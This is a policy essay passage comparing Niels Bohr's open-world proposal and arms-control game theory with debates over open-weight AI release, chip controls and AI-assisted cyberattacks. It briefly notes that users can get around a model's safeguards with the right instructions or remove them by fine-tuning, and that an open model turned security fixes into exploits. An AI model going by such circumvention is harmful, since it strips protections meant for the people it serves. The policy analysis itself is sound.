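New START's regular inspections did not build trust by themselves. Each government knew a good deal about the other's missiles but distrusted it more every year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty, complaining that Western governments had just helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. He may have been looking for an excuse, but a country at war has an obvious reason not to show its bases to its enemy's main supplier. Russia also stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, the signals a missile transmits during a test flight. The United States responded in kind, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* records.

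New START expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should already have begun, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals, and neither country has a right to inspect the other's, though both can still observe by satellite. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) argues that the decline of arms control diplomacy may have no immediate effect but makes misjudgements more likely, both in peacetime and in a crisis.

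China has never accepted such inspections. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found more than 200 missile silos under construction in its western deserts. They could not tell how many would hold missiles or why China wanted them. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, told the Open World Conference in 2025 that a decline in open information and free exchange had raised the risk of an arms race and of nuclear conflict between powers such as China and the United States. He partly blamed nuclear deterrence for this, arguing that governments that feel safe behind it have less reason to settle their rivalries and so understand each other less and less.

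At the same conference Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, said that secrecy was growing in countries that had once been more open. Some governments released a great deal of information during the Cold War and more in the decade after it. They became more cautious when they discovered that weapons information was spreading, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and reclassified some documents. Kristensen accepts that some nuclear information has to stay secret. But he thinks the balance between secrecy and openness matters most when relations are bad, because people then fill the gaps with worst-case assumptions. Governments tend to become more secretive as relations get worse.

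On 19 November 2026 Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. Xi, however, left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for the dialogue.

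## Formal models of openness in an arms race

Bohr thought states would arm because they could not see what their rivals were doing, but whether openness would stop them depends on why they want the weapon. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, allows a cleaner test of his reasoning than the history since 1953. A modeller can change what two states know about each other and hold everything else fixed, although the result then depends on the model's assumptions.

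### When knowing a rival's intentions is enough

Suppose two states each decide whether to build a bomb or refrain, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one state gets from each outcome, and the other state faces the same choice. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

| | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It refrains** | 4 | 0 |
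| **It builds** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability this state assigns to its rival refraining. Refraining gives it 4*p* on average, and building gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Refraining is therefore better if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* is above two thirds. A state that is 60 per cent sure its rival will refrain will build, because it expects 2.6 from building and 2.4 from refraining. If it becomes 80 per cent sure, it will refrain.

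This is the kind of arms race Bohr described, in which both states build weapons even though both would prefer that neither did. Political disclosure alone could stop it, because a state only has to learn what its rival intends.

But a state planning to build also wants its rival to refrain, since it then gets 3 instead of 2. So it will promise to refrain even though it intends to build, and a promise alone proves little. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) finds that talk can still help in a similar game, in which each state has a small chance of being a committed armer, which builds whatever the other does. Without talk, that small chance makes an arms race certain under some conditions. States that are only just willing to refrain build as a precaution, which gives slightly more willing states a reason to build too, and so on. But if committed armers are rare enough,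 letting the states talk first can bring the probability of a race close to zero, even though talking doesn't change the payoffs.

An honest promise may also stop being true. Patell and Guest (2026) give two reasons in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which discusses how the United States could reassure rivals if it were about to gain a decisive lead in AI. A country's behaviour today is weak evidence of what it will do once it is much stronger, and its leaders or their aims may change. Both problems would have applied to a promise from Roosevelt to Stalin in 1944. Roosevelt did not yet have the bomb, and by the time the United States had one, Truman was president.

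### When it pays to build alone

Now suppose that a lone builder gets 5 instead of 3, because it values being the only country with the bomb more than a world without one. Building gives 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from refraining for every possible *p*. A state will build even if certain that its rival will refrain. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and disclosing their intentions cannot help them.

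Inspection can help, because it reduces what a cheat can expect to gain. Suppose that inspectors catch a lone builder with probability *d*, and that it then loses 4, perhaps because other countries punish it. A lone builder now gets 5 − 4*d* on average. If *d* is 0.5 this comes to 3, which restores the first game. More generally, a state refrains if *p* is above 2/(1 + 4*d*):

| Chance of catching a lone builder | Its average payoff | How sure a state must be that its rival will refrain |
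|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 0.25 | 4 | Certain, and then it does not mind either way |
| 0.5 | 3 | More than 67 per cent |
| 1 | 1 | More than 40 per cent |

Political disclosure still matters even when inspection is perfect. A state that expects its rival to build should still build, since it gets 2 instead of 0. Inspection access makes refraining worthwhile if the other side refrains, and political disclosure helps each side believe that the other will.

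Bohr wanted both, but he was assuming something like the first game when he hoped that an early conversation would lead to agreement. The evidence about Stalin, who wanted a bomb in case of another world war, fits the second game better. In that case, telling him about the project in 1944 could have prevented an arms race only if it had led to inspection and somebody had imposed the penalty.

### The transparency-security trade-off

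The example assumes that inspection has no downside for an honest state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is usually false, and that the trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their basic model, one state may arm and the other watches it. The watching state can attack, build up its own forces, or offer better terms on whatever the two are disputing. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state still notices it with probability *τ*, which is higher when monitors are present. A deal without monitors can hold only if

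*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is what a cheating state gains if its weapon works, and *δ* is a number below 1 that gives later benefits less weight. The left side is the most that the cheating state can lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. If the temptation is large, *τ* must be large too. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

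If monitors learned only whether a state was arming, the two states could always make a deal not to arm, however tempting it was to cheat. If monitors noticed a weapons programme on the day it began, the other state could respond as quickly as it could have without a deal. The deal would therefore not weaken that state, and both states would save the cost of arming. This is the best formal support for Bohr's open world, because the deal would work even between enemies who did not trust each other.

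But monitors usually learn other things, such as where the air defences are. The watching state may then do better by using this knowledge to attack, or to arm more effectively, than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore also has to meet a security requirement, which limits how much the monitors can see. If this limit is below the openness needed to deter cheating, no deal is possible. Bohr's "compensating guarantee of common security" was meant to solve this problem. In the model, such a guarantee would have to include a believable promise by the watching state not to exploit what it learned.

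The trade-off is worse when the weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because monitors then have to look in more places, and when the inspected state keeps many other secrets at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, which inspectors can enforce at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which might require them to search many military bases. This supports Bohr's decision to base control on the active materials.

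### The evidence for the trade-off

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and the inspectors needed access to his palaces. The United States was meanwhile trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding weapons.

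Between the world wars, governments limited battleships without inspectors but failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because the British feared inspectors would see how few supplies they had. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They later devised a sensor for a missile plant that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

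Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races but doesn't show how much of them the trade-off explains. The 1987 case also shows that the trade-off depends partly on who is judging it. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, but only after Gorbachev took power. Political change may therefore explain some of what Coe and Vaynman attribute to better inspection methods. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman has since argued in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by a change of leader can itself make arms control possible.

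### Applying the trade-off to 1946

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the 1946 talks, but their theory fits the talks well. The temptation to cheat was strong, because a few secret bombs matter much more when nobody else has any than when everyone has hundreds. The Americans had no satellites and could see little of the Soviet Union from outside, so Gromyko's plan, which relied mainly on promises, did not meet the transparency requirement. Baruch's plan failed the security requirement, because its uranium survey could also have guided American bombers.

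The trade-off affected the Americans too. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspection of both countries would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The CIA expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. When both states can arm, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

In the model, the watching state offers the other better terms on the matters they are disputing in return for restraint. The American plans included no such concessions over Germany or Eastern Europe, which Stalin might have valued more than a share in atomic power.

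### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

Bohr also wanted scientific and technical progress to be public. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that this could make a race more dangerous. They modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, but say the model also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage. The danger they modelled is an accident that harms everyone, rather than a war.

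Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

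The table gives the safety level, capped at 1, that teams choose when each does the best it can against the others. In the formulas, *x* is a team's own capability and *Δ* is the leader's margin over the second team. The last two columns apply the model to two teams.

| What the teams know | Safety level | Risk of disaster if *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 | Risk of disaster if *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
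| Nobody's capability, not even their own | *μ*/(*en*) | 0 | 50 per cent |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* for the leader | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) know that one leads by 0.3, the leader sets its safety level at 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At any higher level, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions and would gain from doing so. If each team knew only its own capability, a strong team would expect to be well ahead and so could be careful. Weak teams would take large risks but would rarely win.

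More knowledge can reduce the risk in this model. In the last column, where the rivals are less hostile and precautions matter more than capability, the teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. In both columns they are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, but no government could arrange that.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins and that no team can leave the race or make an agreement. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Bohr wanted openness in order to get an agreement, so their result does not refute him. But it does suggest a danger in partial openness, where rivals learn that they are nearly level and have no way to stop racing.

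### When progress decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the first wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

In this formula *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state has a 62 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 95 per cent chance if *m* is 6.

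When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart now compete less, while those that are close cut corners. In the paper's main example, with very hostile states, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. When a small lead is not decisive, a state gains little by cutting corners, so even close rivals stay fairly careful.

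Emery-Xu and his co-authors conclude that openness is most useful early in a technology's development, when luck matters more. This partly supports Bohr's preference for acting early, though his reason was different. By 1944, however, the Americans knew fairly well what they had to build, so a lead was already more decisive than it had been in 1939.

Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics, because they use only one example for each combination of knowledge and distance. They blame the missile race of the late 1950s partly on Soviet exaggeration, which made the Americans think they were behind. But the Americans kept building missiles after learning from satellites that they were not behind. They also contrast the space race, which followed a very public Soviet success, with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not lead its rivals to start their own.

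*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader discloses technical knowledge but does not have to reveal how to build the weapon. When being ahead is very valuable, the agreement works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

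### Models in which states can stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to build superintelligent AI and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk that the winner loses control of its system, which harms both states. Their choice depends largely on how bad they think losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

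The paper's formulas give two thresholds for two evenly matched states that both think winning is everything and that a small lead will probably decide the race. If the states think losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both race, as in the illustration where a lone builder gets 5. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause. Between these thresholds, each will pause if it expects the other to, as in the illustration where a lone builder gets 3. Learning a rival's intentions can make the difference between a race and a pause only in this middle range.

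Other writers disagree about which of these situations is realistic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma because states value their strength relative to their rivals, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The disagreement is about what winning would bring, which cannot be settled mathematically.

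Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that disclosure could also help by showing states that a technology is more dangerous than they thought, since they may then no longer want to win the race. Bohr hoped for something like this when he wrote that the bomb would make mutual confidence urgent. But the model assumes that a disaster would harm the winner as much as the loser. In 1945 the danger from an atomic bomb fell mainly on countries that did not have one, which gave Stalin a reason to speed up his own programme.

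## Bohr's case and the case for open AI research

Some advocates of open AI research now cite Bohr. They mostly want companies and universities to publish papers, code or trained models, whereas Bohr wanted rival governments to open their laboratories, factories and armies to one another. Both arguments start from a similar distrust of secrecy, but a government could accept Bohr's argument in full and still object when a company publishes its most capable model.

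### What AI developers can open

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, call a model open-weight if anyone can download the weights and freely modify the model. Many developers who release weights keep back the training data and some of the code, so their models are not open source in the traditional sense. Outsiders can run and alter such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or see everything that went into it.

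A developer can disclose more than its models' weights. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and noted that a laboratory can be more open about some than others. As an extreme case, he imagined a laboratory with always-on webcams and microphones, so that outsiders could listen to management meetings. That laboratory would come closer to Bohr's open world than one that publishes its weights, because outsiders would learn what it was planning.

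### Why advocates want openness

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is one of the best-known advocates of open AI research. In *Learning Abstractions*, a dialogue in *Dædalus* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he says that researchers who do not publish can easily fool themselves. He had seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of industrial laboratories and look amazing because nobody had challenged or checked them. Other scientists can test a published result, and authors who expect tough reviewers use better methods. Secrecy protected Groves's forecast of a twenty-year atomic lead from this kind of checking.

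Outside scrutiny may matter even more for safety than for performance. Bostrom pointed out that developers get plenty of objective feedback on what a system can do but less on whether it is safe, so wishful thinking can more easily distort their view of its safety. At the Open World Conference in Copenhagen in November 2025, the computer scientist Isabelle Augenstein said that language researchers now build on models that only a few developers know much about. Other scientists cannot properly debunk exaggerated claims about the models' performance unless they can reproduce the results.

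But outsiders can examine a model without a public release. A company can give independent testers access and let them report what they find, which resembles the inspection access that Bohr wanted. Releasing the weights also doesn't give scientists the training data, which they would need to reproduce the model. The need for scrutiny is therefore a strong reason to publish research and give evaluators access, but a weaker reason to release the weights of a dangerous model.

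LeCun also thinks that secrecy slows down the people who practise it, though he accepts that they might hold back more research for safety or geopolitical reasons. In his view, a problem that people can solve in secret was probably not very hard, and nobody has a monopoly on good ideas. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about seven hundred citations before its authors presented it at a conference, because they had posted it online.

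The Manhattan Project counts against the stronger version of this claim. Its scientists solved very hard problems in secret, although they started from published physics and Groves's compartmentalization slowed them. Today the most capable AI models belong to companies that do not release the weights. These companies have also drawn heavily on published research, so LeCun may be right that the whole field would move faster in the open. But faster progress is not clearly an advantage. Bostrom worried that it would leave less time to work out how to control advanced AI.

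Other arguments concern power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes LeCun as saying that proprietary systems "that will soon mediate everyone's digital diet" are a greater short-term danger than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones. It also quotes another advocate, who accuses lobbyists for large companies of telling policymakers that AI is so dangerous that large models need government licences, and who says that some of those companies would rather not compete with open source. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

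Open models have spread widely. Özcan and colleagues report that by July 2025 Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, hosted more than 200,000 that generate text. GitHub, a site for sharing code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. It also counted more contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The economic benefits are harder to measure, and Özcan and colleagues mostly infer them from studies of open science and open-source software.

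Bostrom agreed that openness makes one developer less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. But he added that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and rich governments and companies can buy more of it. A small firm with open weights can use a strong model without permission, but it still cannot afford the data centre to train the next one.

Supporters of open AI research come closest to Bohr when they hope that shared science will calm rivalry between states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* calls properly calibrated openness positive sum, meaning everyone can gain from it. Bostrom argued that shared gains might make a race less dangerous, because developers who expect to benefit even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to co-operate.

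They can expect this only if they believe the winner will still share at the end. Bostrom warned that a developer's present openness is not a credible promise if it can stop publishing at any time. In 2017 he described OpenAI as having openness built into its brand. The research group Epoch AI lists OpenAI's best models of April 2026 as available only through the company's own service, although OpenAI had released the weights of a weaker model in 2025. Meta released its most advanced models with open weights in 2025, but the same list shows its Muse Spark model of April 2026 as closed. Both companies may have had good reasons for keeping these models closed, but a rival that had relaxed because they were publishing would have made a mistake.

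### Bostrom's trade-offs

Bostrom thought that almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques cheaply. He was much less sure about openness in the final stages of a race to build AI that surpasses humans. If every team has the same code, many will be close behind the leader, who will have little time to spare. The models in "Formal models of openness in an arms race" describe why close rivals cut corners on safety.

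Bostrom gives the example of a leading developer that finishes a powerful system and needs another six months to build and test the means of controlling it. With a two-year lead, the developer can wait and still be ahead. But Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If the developers of open-weight models kept up their pace, a company with a four-month lead could fall behind them by stopping for six months. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes a system slower or less capable.

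Bostrom doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, as some people hope, partly because openness encourages developers to build on the same code. Their systems might then all have the same flaw.

His conclusions differed for each kind of openness, and they correspond roughly to the distinctions in Bohr's proposal:

| What a developer discloses | Bostrom's assessment | Nearest kind of openness in Bohr's proposal |
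|---|---|---|
| Goals, plans and how it governs itself | Generally welcome, because it can build trust | Political disclosure |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: it helps society prepare but may intensify a race | Political disclosure |
| Safety techniques | Good, if it does not give away much else | Technical disclosure |
| Science and source code | Beneficial early on, dangerous close to advanced AI | Technical disclosure |

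Bostrom and Bohr both wanted to tell rivals about plans before giving them the technology, but for different reasons. Bohr thought that a frank approach would make an agreement on control possible, and he planned to release the technical knowledge once governments had reached one. Bostrom worried about what would happen if developers released technical knowledge without such an agreement.

### Who invokes Bohr

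Speakers at the Copenhagen conference marking 75 years since the Open Letter applied Bohr's ideas to nuclear weapons and several new technologies. Ole Wæver, a professor of international politics at the University of Copenhagen, credited Bohr with predicting that states which secretly pursued a first-mover advantage would gain nothing lasting and start an arms race. Wæver thought Bohr could predict this because he understood the technology so well. Anyone who wants to apply Bohr's reasoning to AI, quantum computing or climate engineering therefore needs a similar understanding of that field.

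Wæver wants people to ask, for each technology, whether the danger grows as more people get hold of it or whether transparency would reduce it, rather than assume that openness always improves security. He also wants them to compare the means of attack and defence, both in a crisis, when a government may be tempted to strike first, and over a long arms race.

This follows Bohr, who based his confidence in control on facts about uranium. Wæver's questions may also have different answers for different uses of AI. If a model can find flaws in software, the software's owners can also use it to find the flaws and repair them. But if a model helps somebody design a disease, the defenders may have to develop a vaccine and get it to millions of people.

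In her speech to the conference, *History proved him right*, Denmark's science minister, Christina Egelund (2025), presented Bohr's openness as a practical requirement for security in the age of AI. She said that every major failure had come from "secrecy, suspicion and fear". The nuclear record does not fully support this claim, since the superpowers kept building missiles after learning from satellites how few the other side had.

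Egelund also defended measures to protect research and spoke of welcoming "trusted partners". This is a reasonable policy for a small country worried about espionage, but Bohr wanted the United States to open itself to the Soviet Union, which it did not trust, and expected trust to follow. Openness only among trusted partners excludes the governments most likely to be rivals in an arms race.

According to the University Post's *Can openness save us?* (2025), the Danish government tightened its controls on research with China in selected fields that January. Wæver feared that imprecise rules would lead everyone to drop their Chinese partners as a precaution, which he called "just stupid". Theis Lange, one of the conference's organisers, accepted that researchers cannot share everything with everyone, but wanted the discussion to start from openness instead of fear.

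The physicist Klaus Mølmer observed that long passages of Bohr's letter still fit if one replaces nuclear technology with AI, quantum technology or genetics, though he granted that the new threats are less imminent and very different in kind. The passages fit partly because Bohr wrote them in general terms. His reasons for thinking inspectors could do their job were much more specific and do not apply as easily to these technologies.

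The historian Jahnavi Phalkey pointed out that much research infrastructure now belongs to companies, whereas states led the science of Bohr's time. In 1945 the US government could have opened Los Alamos to foreigners. A government that promised the same openness about AI today would also have to compel or persuade private companies to comply.

The science writer Ashutosh Jogalekar has drawn on Bohr to argue for an international treaty on AI. A treaty is closer to Bohr's proposal than open weights are, because governments would accept obligations to one another.

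### Comparing the two cases

Bohr and the advocates of open AI agree that a technical lead does not last, and that secrecy makes outsiders suspicious and can mislead the people inside. But Bohr wanted the leading country to use its temporary advantage to get an agreement, while someone who releases a model's weights gives up part of the advantage and asks for nothing in return.

| | Bohr's open world | Release of a model's weights |
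|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments, by agreement | One developer |
| Who gets access | Other governments, and in time everyone | Anyone with the hardware to run the model |
| What others must do in return | Open themselves in the same way | Nothing |
| What outsiders learn | What a state is building and preparing for | What one finished model can do |
| What remains under control | Active materials | Very little, once people have copies |
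| Whether the discloser can stop | Partly: it can expel inspectors but not take back knowledge | No |

Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button", because people can copy them indefinitely. Users can also cheaply get around a model's safeguards with the right instructions, or remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can weaken the safeguards by accident. A licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce. Meta's licence excluded military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

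Some of Bohr's disclosures would have been irreversible, as releasing model weights is, because nobody can take back a published discovery. But a country that learned how to build a bomb would still have needed the fissile material, whereas an AI developer who releases weights has already done the expensive part, the training. Releasing weights is therefore more like handing out plutonium than publishing a bomb design in how much work it leaves for the recipient, though most open models are far less dangerous than a bomb.

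Bohr was also thinking of a small number of states, and his Open Letter did not solve the problem of many individuals having access to a dangerous technology. Governments can negotiate, inspect each other and threaten retaliation. They can do little of this with an unknown person who downloads a model. Bostrom gave the example of a destructive microorganism that is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. The more people who can make it, the more likely it is that one of them will release it.

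An open world for AI would look quite different from a world of open weights. The United States and China could tell each other about their largest training projects, admit each other's inspectors to their data centres, and say what they intended to do with the results, all without publishing a single model. If every company published its weights while both governments ran secret military projects, each government would have as much reason as before to fear what the other was building.

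### Whether AI has an equivalent of active materials

Bohr's system of control depended on essential materials that were hard to make in secret. The most likely equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) compares chips to enriched uranium because developers need large numbers of them to train an advanced model. The United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power, so their governments could supervise most of it.

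Klyman and Piliero nevertheless think the differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter more than the similarities. They argue that inspectors can distinguish a peaceful nuclear programme from a military one, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. There is no such distinction in AI, because a model that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, object to the nuclear analogy on similar grounds, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon.

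India's use of a research reactor showed that the line was less clear for atomic energy than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had wanted to deal with this problem by reserving all dangerous work for an international authority.

Governments would find it hard to apply that rule to chips. Thousands of companies have legitimate uses for them, so an inspector who found an undeclared data centre would still have to learn what its owners were computing. The board had hoped to avoid having to judge intentions in this way. A rule limited to the largest training projects would be easier to enforce, since few organisations could break it, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less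 earlier.

Controlling chips also works mainly before a model exists. Guarding plutonium can prevent a bomb even if the design is public, but once a model's weights are published, guarding chips can only limit how many copies people run at once. So governments that want to use chips as Bohr wanted to use active materials also have to decide which weights developers may release. An advocate of open weights who appeals to Bohr has to reject or replace this part of his system.

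The private sector is a further complication, since Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments. They suggest that states make rules about behaviour instead of trying to contain the technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. The American and Chinese governments could notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training projects. Such political disclosure between rivals is one of the more Bohr-like ideas in the debate, although Klyman and Piliero present it as an alternative to nuclear precedents.

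### How long a lead lasts in 2026

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and as of May, the gap on that index had averaged 8 points since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's findings from the summer of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, separates tests with public questions from those with private ones.

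| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

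The longer gap on private tests may be more accurate, because a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on public questions. But all the estimates are in months, whereas the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. The estimates strongly support Bohr's view that leads are temporary.

The gap between closed and open models is short partly because rivals catch up quickly and partly because some of them then choose to publish their weights, so it does not show that dangerous capabilities must reach everyone. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. If these companies had kept their weights private, the United States would still have had close competitors, but criminals could not have downloaded the models. Similarly, the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in 1949 but did not give its bombs away. Bohr's argument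 about temporary leads concerns rival states, so it does not show that secrecy towards everyone else is useless.

### Misuse and defence

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining software designed for testing a company's own defences with either cheap, capable open models or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October.

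This is evidence that open models help criminals, but it is hard to say how much. The NCSC did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so some would have happened even if every developer had kept its weights private. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC also found that they exploited familiar weaknesses, that the attackers' tools were noisy and so easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

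Defenders use AI too. Three weeks earlier, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He noted that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

But publishing a repair can help attackers. Firefox, an open-source web browser, makes its security fixes public before users receive the update, so an attacker could use the published code to find the flaw and exploit it first. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The problem resembles the trade-off between transparency and security in arms control.

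The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used an open model to help defend itself during a security breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated because criminals can change their methods in a week and a hospital can't.

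Bohr's argument does not help settle whether wider access to AI research would help defenders more than attackers. He assumed there was no adequate defence against the atomic bomb, so he never had to consider that question. His reasoning also does not support unrestricted release as a way of arming defenders.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Because software can be repaired, a short lead is more valuable in AI than it was with the bomb. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. It calls the risk of misuse from openly releasing a dangerous model persistent and irreversible. In April 2026, two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen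 since it began testing.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of this ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The same month, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

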